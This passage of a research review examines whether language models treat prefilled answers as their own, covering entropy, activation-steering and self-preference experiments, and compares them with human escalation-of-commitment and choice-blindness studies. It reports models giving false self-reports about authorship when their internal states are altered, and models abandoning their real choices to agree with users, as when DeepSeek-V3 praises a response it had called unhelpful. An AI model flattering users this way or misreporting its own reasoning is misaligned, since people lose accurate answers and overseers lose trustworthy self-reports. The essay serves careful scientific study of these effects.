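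A model can also accept inserted text as its own but reject the position in it. Wang and colleagues repeated the test with 331 moral questions and questions about the model's own conduct. With inserted reasoning, Opus 4.5 abandoned the position in 86.8 percent of cases, compared with 48.7 percent on the harmless choices, while its balanced accuracy at recognising inserted text fell from 67.2 to 52.7 percent. One inserted answer was that waking a niece for school is wrong. Opus gave the opposite answer and added that its first response had been "overthinking it to an absurd degree".

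### How models react to their own writing

The "me" or "not me" question can miss a reaction that the model doesn't report. G. and Lindsey looked for one in the entropy of a model's predictions, which measures how uncertain the model is about the next token. Entropy is 0.69 nats when the model splits its probability evenly between two tokens, and 0.06 nats when it gives one of them 99 percent and the other 1 percent.

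In one experiment, the chat version of Llama-3.1-70B read answers that it and four other models had given to the same 20 prompts. Each answer appeared in the model's turn, in the user's turn or outside any chat format. Llama was least uncertain when reading its own text in all three positions. Placing text in the model's turn also lowered Llama's uncertainty, whoever had written it.

To test whether Llama's writing is simply easy to predict, G. and Lindsey had five models read their own and one another's answers in the model's turn. Each model had its lowest entropy on its own answers. Llama before chat training showed almost no difference between text from its chat version and text from other sources.

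The effect was absent in models with about 2 billion parameters and largest in those with about 70 billion, where the gap was 0.1 to 0.4 nats. The researchers also followed OLMo-3 32B through its training. After fine-tuning on example conversations, the model was more certain on its own text only when that text appeared in the model's turn. Training on pairs of preferred and rejected answers extended the difference to the user's turn and to plain text. A final stage of reinforcement learning widened the difference.

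Part of the effect seems to come from surprise, which is low when a model reads its own writing. When G. and Lindsey altered Llama's activations to represent a more surprising input, the entropy of its next prediction rose.

An inserted opening can make a model more uncertain even when the model wrote it, if it wrote it in reply to a different prompt. The researchers took the words "Haggis is" from Llama's reply to a request to describe haggis and put them at the start of its reply to "Think of a food and explain why you find it interesting". Llama was more uncertain for the rest of that reply than when the same words followed the original request. The raw model showed the opposite pattern, probably because the opening narrowed a very open question.

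G. and Lindsey conclude that a model's behaviour after a prefilled response differs from its natural behaviour. However, they measured uncertainty about the next token, not whether a model keeps an answer when challenged. Greater certainty while continuing its own text might make a model less likely to change its answer, but their experiments don't test that.

### Changing the internal states behind the verdict

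A model could judge whether an answer is its own by rereading the conversation and estimating what it would have said, or by using the internal states it computed while reading the question. In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, Lindsey (2025) tried to distinguish these two methods by changing those states without changing the text.

Lindsey, who works at Anthropic, showed Claude models a sentence and asked for the first word that came to mind. He then forced the reply to be an unrelated word, such as "bread", and asked whether the model had meant to say it or had said it by accident. The models usually called it an accident.

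He next recorded the activity that the word "bread" normally produces in the model and subtracted the average activity for other words. He added the resulting pattern to the model's states at the sentence before the forced reply. Claude Opus 4.1 then more often accepted that it had intended the word, and sometimes invented a reason for having thought of it.

Lindsey repeated this with 50 pairs of sentences and words. Adding the pattern for a different word did not have the same effect. Neither did adding the right pattern after the reply, at the question about whether it was an accident. The effect also depended on which layer he changed. Opus 4 and Opus 4.1 showed it most strongly, and many of the other Claude models showed it more weakly. He describes such abilities as "highly unreliable and context-dependent".

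G. and Lindsey ran a related test on Llama-3.1-70B. They told the model to answer a question and then report whether someone else had written the start of its answer. Given an open question, Llama chose a food to discuss and correctly reported that nobody had. When the researchers replaced its stored calculations for that question with those for a request to describe haggis, it reported that its answer had been prefilled. They could produce this false report for all eight topics they tried, though not always at the same point in the reply.

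The reverse also worked. After "Think of a food", Llama correctly identified "Haggis is" as inserted, but replacing the stored states with those for the haggis request made it treat the opening as its own. In the five subjects where Llama reliably noticed short openings, the replacement lowered the probability it gave to "prefilled" from between 56 and 99 percent to below 1 percent in four and 16 percent in the fifth. The replacement still worked when the researchers made it just before the model began to examine its answer.

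Both experiments show that the verdict depends on earlier internal states as well as on the visible words. G. and Lindsey interpret those states as a stored intention that the model compares with the answer. But replacing the states for a question may instead change how the model represents the question. If it now represents the request as one about haggis, it could judge an answer about pizza foreign and one about haggis normal without any record of a plan. Similarly, adding "bread" to the states at a sentence could make the word seem naturally associated with that sentence.

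*Latent Introspection* (2026) also found that a model's earlier states can affect a later report. Researchers added a concept to the model's stored states, removed the source of the change and then asked the model whether anyone had injected a concept. The change had a negligible effect on the answer unless the prompt explained how such a change might be detectable. With that explanation, the model detected 39.9 percent of the changes and gave false alarms in 0.8 percent of the unaltered cases.

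In Llama, the change in entropy and the reported verdict on whether the text was the model's own depended on different internal signals. G. and Lindsey split the effect of the replaced states into a part that represented surprise and entropy and a part that did not. Only the second part changed the verdict, and it reproduced the whole effect. A model could therefore react to foreign text while reporting that the text is its own.

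### Answers that the model really wrote

Khullar and colleagues found that models rated work they had just generated more favourably than the same work shown in a user's turn. Telling the models who had written the work had little effect, and the bias was weaker or absent for work by others. An experiment that inserts someone else's answer could therefore miss an effect that appears when the model generated the answer itself.

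In *Self-Preference Is Weak or Absent in Verifiable Instruction-Following Revision*, Guey and Bougault (2026) found that actually having written a draft did not make models resist corrections to it. Models wrote drafts under simple rules, such as using only capital letters or including a certain word. A program, rather than another model, identified drafts that broke a rule and edits that fixed them without breaking another. The researchers then offered one such edit either to the model that had written the draft, in the same conversation, or to a different model in a new conversation. They did not tell either model that the program had approved the edit.

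Across 85 drafts by four models, the model that wrote a draft rejected 15.3 percent of the good edits to it, while the other models rejected 20.4 percent. This 5.1-point difference is the opposite of what we would see if models defended their own drafts more, but its 95 percent interval extends from 12.9 points in the same direction to 2.7 points in the other.

The comparison has a serious weakness, because it compares each draft's author with different models. Authors from all four model families rejected between 13.7 and 17.5 percent of the edits, whereas outside judges rejected between 8.8 and 43.6 percent. A strict outside judge could hide an author's tendency to defend its own draft. Giving the same model its draft again in a new conversation, as text in the user's turn, would remove that problem.

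In a small pilot, Guey and Bougault kept the judge the same and varied only a sentence saying who had written the draft. Two models accepted 44.3 percent of the good edits when the draft was labelled as their own and 43.5 percent when it was labelled as another model's. The evidence is weak because the pilot used only 11 drafts, but it agrees with the small effects of stated authorship that Satla and Nagaraj found.

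The researchers also sorted the authors' 39 rejections in the main test by the reason given. In 38, the author objected that the edit was inadequate or damaged something else, such as a limerick's rhyme. In the other, the reason was a preference for the original. These explanations can't rule out attachment, because a model attached to its draft could still produce a respectable objection.

This test may also be easy to pass, because the edits were small and the model could check them against its instructions. A model that rates its own work generously might still accept an obvious repair. The result is weak evidence of how models treat corrections to essays, plans or uncertain answers, where they have more room to disagree.

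### Reading experiments that use inserted answers

In their even-number task, Kumaran and colleagues planted wrong letters in Gemma's turn, and Gemma changed most of them. This counts against a strong ownership effect only if Gemma took the letters for its own, which the recognition results make less certain. A single letter has no style that could mark it as foreign, but a wrong answer to a question that Gemma always gets right is a very improbable token. Gemma might therefore have treated it differently from an answer it had generated, even if it would have said "me" when asked who wrote it.

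If models recognised Tsui's inserted errors as foreign, they would probably correct more of them, so recognition is unlikely to explain the blind spot he found. Ni's replays largely avoid this problem because Qwen had written the answers itself, in response to the same questions. Unfamiliar wording is therefore unlikely to explain the small difference between own and quoted replays.

If models explicitly recognise inserted answers at the rates Wang and colleagues measured, the measured ownership effect is more likely to shrink than to disappear completely. Suppose a model keeps an answer 10 percentage points more often when it takes the answer for its own, but not when it recognises the answer as inserted. If it recognises 9 percent of inserted answers, the measured effect will be 9.1 points, and if it recognises 40 percent, the effect will be 6 points. The loss could be larger if the model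 also treats foreign text differently without being able to report it.

Where possible, researchers should therefore sample answers from the model instead of inventing them. A model that gives a certain answer 5 percent of the time will produce it about once in 20 attempts, and researchers can then place that answer in either the model's turn or the user's. Huang and Zhang did this with unusual moral verdicts. The method works best on questions where the model is unsure, and it can't supply an error the model almost never makes, such as 1 + 1 = 3.

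If researchers have to invent an answer, they can use a separate copy of the conversation to ask the model whether it wrote that answer, so that the question doesn't influence the main result. They should ask before the model gives its final answer, because a change of mind could suggest that the first answer wasn't its own. They should also include answers the model did write, to count how often it wrongly labels them as not its own.

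## Comparison with human commitment and self-justification

People also hold on to their own decisions, and psychologists have studied whether they do so because the decisions are theirs. Barry Staw's classic experiment, *Knee-Deep in the Big Muddy* (1976), introduced the idea of escalation of commitment, which means putting more into a failing course of action because one is responsible for choosing it.

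### Responsibility for a failing investment

Staw's participants played a financial executive at a company with falling profits. One group invested $10 million of research money in one of two divisions, learned how that division had done, and then divided another $20 million between the two. The other group made only the second decision, after reading that someone else had made the first. In each group, some participants learned that the first investment had gone well and others that it had gone badly.

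People were most likely to escalate when they had chosen the division themselves and it had then done badly. This is the closest human counterpart to changing who is said to have given an answer, because the task and the failure stay the same and only the person responsible for the first decision changes.

Besides being responsible for the choice, people who chose a division presumably thought it was the better one, while the others had no say in which division they inherited. A model's own answers have the same initial advantage over planted ones. Staw's comparison with successful investments favours self-justification, because belief in a division should raise the second investment after good results as well as bad ones, whereas a decision mainly needs justifying after it has failed. However, someone who believed strongly in a division might also take its losses as a sign that it needed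 more money.

Later studies have not always found the effect. *Individual Differences and the Escalation of Commitment Paradigm* (Singer and Singer, 1986) repeated the condition in which people were responsible for a failing division and found no escalation. Depending on their personality, participants either cut the division's funding or gave the two divisions similar amounts. The *Knee-deep in the big muddy* entry in FORRT's online record of replications lists one failed replication from 2021 and one with mixed results from 2022. A preregistered study, *A Replication and Extension of Three Studies Investigating Escalation of Commitment* (2025), found partial support for Staw's result. A model that doesn't escalate may therefore be more like people than the classic experiment suggests.

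### A language model as the investor

In *Getting out of the Big-Muddy*, Barkett, Long and Kröger (2025) gave a version of Staw's task to o4-mini, an OpenAI reasoning model from April 2025. They ran 500 trials in each of the four conditions. The table shows how much of the $20 million the model gave to the division that had received the first investment.

| Who made the first investment | It went badly | It went well |
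|---|---|---|
| The model | $4.65 million | $14.41 million |
| A predecessor | $5.18 million | $14.19 million |

The model gave a failing division about a quarter of the money, regardless of who had chosen that division. It gave $0.53 million less when it had made the first investment itself, which is the opposite of escalation.

However, the prompts differed in more than who had chosen the division. In the prompt where the model had made the first investment, senior management was also watching its performance, and its job depended on sound judgment. That could make a model quicker to leave a failing division, which would hide a small tendency to escalate. In the prompt where a predecessor had made the investment, management had hired the model because it was dissatisfied with the earlier leadership, which is also a reason to change course. This second prompt still dated the two investments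 to 1967 and 1972, so the model may have recognised Staw's experiment and drawn on training text that identifies which choice counts as the mistake.

In another version, the model advised an executive who had made the first investment alone. It never supported a plan to reinvest in a failing division. But the model was not responsible for the first decision in any of these trials, so they can't show whether responsibility matters.

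Two further versions did produce heavy investment in failing divisions. In one, two instances of the model exchanged three rounds of messages before deciding. They escalated in 99.2 percent of trials when they decided jointly as peers, and in 46.2 percent when one decided and the other only advised. The size of these investments is uncertain because the paper's table also gives 0.992 and 0.462 as the average shares that went to Consumer Products, and two groups of nearly equal size with those averages can't produce the reported overall average of 0.487.

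In the other version, the model played a vice president who had championed one division for more than 20 years and whose stock options depended on it. The division was now in decline, and the vice president was also going through a divorce and paying a child's university fees. The model gave the division 69 percent of a $50 million budget on average, and at least 60 percent in 97 percent of trials.

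Neither version included a comparison in which someone else had made the first decision. Barkett and colleagues compare the vice president's choices with an even split, but the stock options alone would give the vice president a reason to favour the division. A useful comparison would keep the stock options, the divorce and the fees, but say that the vice president had taken over the division last month.

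The 2,000 trials with the vice president also contain less information than one would expect from so many. The lower quartile and the median were both 64.61 percent, and the upper quartile equalled the maximum, 83.60 percent, so the model must have given one of these two figures in about half of the trials or more. It was playing a part and may have settled on what a person in that position would plausibly do, which it could do without having any stake in the division.

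An older test changed the attribution more directly. Malberg, Poletukhin and colleagues (2024), in *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Cognitive Biases in LLMs*, tested 20 models for 30 biases, using pairs of nearly identical descriptions of a management decision. In the pair for escalation of commitment, one description attributed the past decision to the model and the other attributed it to another actor. The score is the difference between the two answers, each measured from a reference value, divided by the larger of the two. For example, with a reference value of zero, answers of 40 and 50 percent would give a score with a magnitude of 0.2. A score of zero means that the wording made no difference.

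Malberg and colleagues found each of the 30 biases in at least some of the models. This suggests that some models of that period escalated when the decision was their own, but most may have shown no effect. All of these models are long out of date, and nobody seems to have repeated the test on current ones.

### Explaining a choice one did not make

In Staw's experiment, the responsible participants had made the first decision themselves. Other psychologists have told people that they made choices they had not made, much as Wang and Koch told models that a planted position was their previous answer.

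Johansson, Hall and colleagues (2005), in *Failure to detect mismatches between intention and outcome*, showed 120 people 15 pairs of photographs of women and asked which face in each pair they found more attractive. For three of the pairs, the experimenter used a card trick to hand over the photograph the participant had rejected, then asked why the participant had chosen it.

Participants noticed the swap at once in 46 of 354 trials, or 13 percent. Counting every later sign of suspicion, such as remarks in the closing interview, raised the figure to no more than 26 percent. The researchers call this failure to notice "choice blindness". Participants noticed more swaps when they had unlimited time to choose, but not when the two faces looked less alike.

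People explained the choices they had not made as readily as their real ones. Independent raters found no difference in how emotional, detailed or certain the two kinds of explanation were. Some participants praised features that only the swapped face had, so they could not have been reporting their original reasons. Others mentioned a feature that only the face they had really chosen had, such as a smile, which suggests they still had some memory of that face.

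These participants did not have to choose again or answer an objection. The experiment therefore shows that people will explain a choice attributed to them, but not that they will defend it. *Aligning to Illusions* cites later research that comes closer to showing that they will defend it. In that research, swapped choices of faces carried over into people's next choices, and swapped answers to political questions shifted their voting intentions.

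### Rejecting one's own argument

People can also reject their own reasoning when they think it is someone else's. Trouche, Johansson and colleagues (2015), in *The Selective Laziness of Reasoning*, gave 237 people five logic problems, each with five possible answers, and asked them to explain their choices. The participants then saw the problems again, each with another participant's answer and argument, and could change their own answers.

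On one problem, the researchers presented each participant's real answer and argument as another person's, and told the participant that he or she had given a different answer. Among participants who did not report noticing the swap, 56 percent rejected their own argument and kept the answer attributed to them.

The participants were more likely to reject their own arguments for wrong answers (66 percent) than their own arguments for right ones (41 percent). The share who gave a valid answer rose from 41 percent the first time to 62 percent after the swap. People seem to have judged their own arguments better when they thought the arguments were a stranger's.

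To check whether people had improved just by seeing the problem twice, the researchers ran a second experiment with 174 people. Participants first gave a quick, intuitive answer, so they were already seeing each problem for the second time when they wrote their arguments. Among those who did not notice the swap, 58 percent rejected their own argument.

The swap presented participants' own arguments as a stranger's, and answers they had not given as their own. Participants might therefore have rejected an argument because of its supposed author, because it contradicted what they took to be their own view, or both. Trouche and colleagues suggest that people check an argument carefully when they disagree with its conclusion and carelessly when they agree with it. People usually agree with the conclusions of their own arguments. If this explanation is right, they would be just as careless with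 a stranger's argument for something they already believed.

The 56 percent figure also excludes the 53 percent of participants who said, when the researchers described the trick afterwards, that they had noticed it. If they had all stood by their own arguments, the rejection rate for the whole group would have been about 26 percent. Among participants who had answered correctly, 64 percent noticed the trick, compared with 41 percent of the others. *The Selective Laziness of Reasoning*, Discover's article about the study, raises the possibility that some of those who missed the swap were paying little attention to the problems or to their own answers.

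However, the 53 percent who claimed to have spotted the trick probably include some who had not. Only 32 percent of them, or about 17 percent of all participants, could say which problem the researchers had altered.

People's rejection of their own arguments somewhat resembles a result in *The Self-Correction Illusion*, where several models rejected a false claim more often when it was repeated under another label. But the original claim was still in the model's thought when it read the copy, whereas the people had to have forgotten their arguments, or at least not recognised them.

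### Telling models that they chose the other option

In *Aligning to Illusions*, Wenbin Wu tested language models for choice blindness and ran a human version with the same kind of material. Fifty people compared pairs of AI responses, as paid raters do when developers collect preferences for training. After some choices, participants saw the rejected response on the next page, under a heading that identified it as their selection, and were asked to justify choosing it.

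The participants pointed out only 9.0 percent of the 200 swaps, and 39 of the 50 pointed out none. Nine of those 39 described the trick in a final questionnaire, so 40 percent of the participants showed some awareness of the swaps.

The 15 models caught the same kind of error far more often. When they had given reasons for their choice, nine accepted a false account of that choice in at most 1.5 percent of trials, and the other six did so in 4.1 to 33.0 percent.

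The models had an easier task, though, because their choice, their reasons and both responses were still in the conversation. The people saw only the swapped response and had to rely on memory. A person with a written record of the choice would presumably catch most swaps too.

When a model accepted the false account, it could justify the opposite choice as fluently as people did. DeepSeek-V3 first called one response unhelpful and repetitive. After the user said the model had preferred it, DeepSeek-V3 praised the same response as focused and clear. This looks like the human explanations of swapped faces, but the model may only have been agreeing with the user.

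Another condition in the study makes that explanation more plausible. The user correctly described the model's choice, then said that the other response was much better and that the model should reconsider. The median rate of giving in was 91.4 percent across 13 models. So models that reliably corrected a false record of their choice still dropped the real choice when the user disagreed with it.

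### Cognitive dissonance and free choice

Psychologists often explain self-justification by cognitive dissonance. In Leon Festinger's original theory, as *A General Model of Dissonance Reduction* summarises it, people feel discomfort when related thoughts conflict, and the discomfort motivates them to remove the conflict. For example, a smoker who learns about the health risks may quit or may decide that the evidence is weak.

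In a common test, known as induced compliance, researchers ask people to argue for something they oppose and then measure their attitude towards it. The theory predicts that people will move towards the position they argued for, and will move further if they felt free to refuse, because they can't blame orders for having argued for a view they don't hold.

Lehr, Saichandran and colleagues (2025) ran this test on GPT-4o in *Kernels of Selfhood*. They had the model write a positive or negative essay about Vladimir Putin, or an essay about the normal distribution. They then told it to ignore the essay and give its "true perceptions" of Putin on four seven-point questions about his leadership, his effect on Russia, his economic record and his vision.

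In the first study, with 50 essays of each kind, GPT-4o rated Putin higher after a positive essay and lower after a negative one. The second study used 900 conversations and varied how much choice the model appeared to have. In half of them, the researchers told the model which essay to write. In the other half, they told it that it could choose freely, but that they already had plenty of one kind and needed the other. The table shows the average ratings in standard deviations, with the average over the whole study set to zero.

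| Essay | Written under orders | Apparently chosen |
|---|---|---|
| Positive about Putin | +0.846 | +1.241 |
| About the normal distribution | −0.100 | +0.005 |
| Negative about Putin | −0.913 | −1.081 |

The gap between positive and negative essays was 1.76 standard deviations when the model was told which to write and 2.32 when it appeared to have a choice. The appearance of choice widened the gap by about a third, but most of the gap was present without it.

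Lehr and colleagues accept that text in the conversation could explain much of the shift, because a model is likely to continue in the same tone after text praising Putin. They argue that this can't explain why choice matters. They also considered whether GPT-4o wrote more persuasive essays when it had a choice. Claude 3.5 rated all 600 essays about Putin for quality and tone, and adjusting for those ratings left the effect of choice almost unchanged.

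GPT-4o rated Putin's leadership 1.5 points higher, and his effect on Russia two points higher, after choosing a positive essay than after choosing a negative one, according to Harvard Gazette's *Can AI be as irrational as we are?* (2025). The researchers found the same pattern with essays about Xi Jinping and Abdel Fattah El-Sisi.

They describe these effects as far larger than those in people, but the comparison is misleading. Their measure, Cohen's *d*, divides the difference between two groups' averages by the spread within the groups. Runs of a single model probably vary less than the opinions of different people, which would inflate *d*. For example, a shift of one point gives a *d* of 2 if ratings typically differ from their group's average by half a point, but only 0.67 if they differ by a point and a half.

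### The human result that the model was supposed to match

The effect of choice on people is in doubt. The Association for Psychological Science's *Multilab Replication Challenges Long-held Theories on Cognitive Dissonance* reports on an experiment with nearly 4,900 participants in 39 laboratories. Most were students whose universities were supposedly considering higher tuition fees. Some had to write an essay in favour of the increase, some could choose whether to write it, and a control group wrote about something else.

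Students who argued for the increase came to favour it more than the control group did. But those who had a choice changed their attitudes no more than those who had none.

Lehr and colleagues consider it atypical of people that GPT-4o's ratings shifted even when it was told what to write, and they consider the extra effect of choice humanlike. But the large replication found that people's attitudes also shifted when they were told what to write, and it found no extra effect of choice. GPT-4o therefore matched the classic theory on free choice better than the students in the replication did.

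One explanation is that the model learned the pattern from descriptions of dissonance theory. Steven Lehr told the Harvard Gazette that dissonance isn't known to be embedded in language in the way that group-based biases are. But psychology textbooks state explicitly that people change their views more after a free choice, and GPT-4o was almost certainly trained on many of them. The studies did not test this explanation, and the effect could also come from another difference between the two prompts.

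### Criticism and reply

Cummins, Elson and Hussey (2025), in *Cognitive dissonance in large language models is neither cognitive nor dissonant*, repeated the first GPT-4o study in three ways. Each time, either the model wrote the essay or the user supplied one. GPT-4o's ratings of Putin moved towards the essay in every version, including when the user supplied all of the text.

This shows that an essay can influence the model even if the model didn't write it. Authorship may still matter, since the two essays could move the ratings by different amounts. Deference to the user could also have hidden an effect of ownership. The researchers repeated only the first study, so they did not retest the effect of free choice, which is the main evidence for a humanlike process.

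Their theoretical objection applies to both studies. Cummins and colleagues point out that everything a model does in a conversation depends on the text in its context, so "the context" is not an alternative to psychological explanations. Small changes in wording often have large, unexpected effects on models, and the instruction about free choice might be another example, so it is fair to want the choice tested with more than one wording.

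They go too far when they deny that a model meaningfully distinguishes text it generated from text the user provided. The context also includes markers for each turn, and in G. and Lindsey's experiments, Llama was less uncertain when it read text in its own turn. This doesn't establish whether GPT-4o used such a distinction when it rated Putin.

In *Reply to Cummins et al*, Lehr, Saichandran and colleagues (2025) deny that they treated the model as a person. They had written that GPT-4o mimics dissonance and that their results do not suggest it is sentient. They also present new data which, they argue, invalidate the evidence against them. To support their account, such data would need to show that an essay shifts the ratings more when the model wrote it than when the user supplied the same essay.

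Although the original paper uses the word "mimics", it also concludes that GPT-4o has developed the beginnings of a "human-like motivational drive" towards consistency, and some functional counterpart of a self. Those are claims about what produces the behaviour, and someone who accepts all the measurements can still doubt them.

### When behaviour is evidence of a motive

Psychologists disagree about the motive even in people. *Vicarious Dissonance* notes that some theorists think dissonance depends on a person's self-concept, while others point to personal responsibility or social norms. Daryl Bem's self-perception theory explains attitude change without appealing to discomfort. It holds that people infer their attitudes partly from their own behavior, as an observer would. This theory also predicts a larger shift in attitude after a free choice, because an essay that someone chose to write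 is better evidence of their opinion than one they were ordered to write.

GPT-4o could have used its freely chosen essay as evidence of its own view of Putin, much as the visible answer in the latitude task could serve as evidence. The essay would be weak evidence because the researchers had said which one they needed, but people in these experiments are under the same gentle pressure.

With people, researchers can look for signs of the motive besides the attitude change itself. Lehr and colleagues note that studies have linked attitude change to arousal and discomfort, which they say a language model can't experience. Their only evidence for a drive in GPT-4o is therefore the ratings that the drive is supposed to explain. Measuring something inside the model might help if it predicted which conversations would produce a large shift and if changing it altered the ratings, but neither study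 of the essays attempted this.

The behaviour also has different origins in people and language models. Researchers have found consistency effects in animals without language, such as monkeys, so the tendency in people may predate language. A language model learns from text in which people defend their decisions, regret them and make excuses for them. Later training may add a habit of giving coherent replies, and the conversation contains an earlier answer for the model to stay consistent with. A model could pick up the outward pattern from any of these without acquiring the concern for reputation or self-respect that produced it in people.

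None of this proves that models lack such a motive. In *A rebuttal of two common deflationary stances against LLM cognition*, Hussain, Mata and Wulff argue that critics who dismiss models as "just" next-token predictors should say which ability the models lack and show that they lack it. Next-word prediction describes the task, which a system could in principle perform through many different internal processes.

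Varying the stated author of the essay about Putin would be more informative than arguing over the label. Researchers could show GPT-4o its essay in a new conversation and tell it that either it or another assistant wrote the essay, and that the author either chose the topic freely or followed orders. If the model is justifying its own conduct, free choice should matter only when the essay is attributed to it. If it treats any freely written essay as better evidence about Putin, choice should matter just as much when the essay is attributed to another assistant.

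Self-justification is harder to separate from the model inferring its own opinion from its essay, because an essay attributed to another assistant is evidence of that assistant's opinion, which need not affect the model's. Researchers could ask the model what each author really thinks of Putin. If the model uses its essay only to infer its own opinion, it should draw the same inference about the other assistant from the same facts. Self-justification would be a more plausible explanation if the model shifted its own ratings further than that inference supports, mainly when the essay conflicted with its earlier view.
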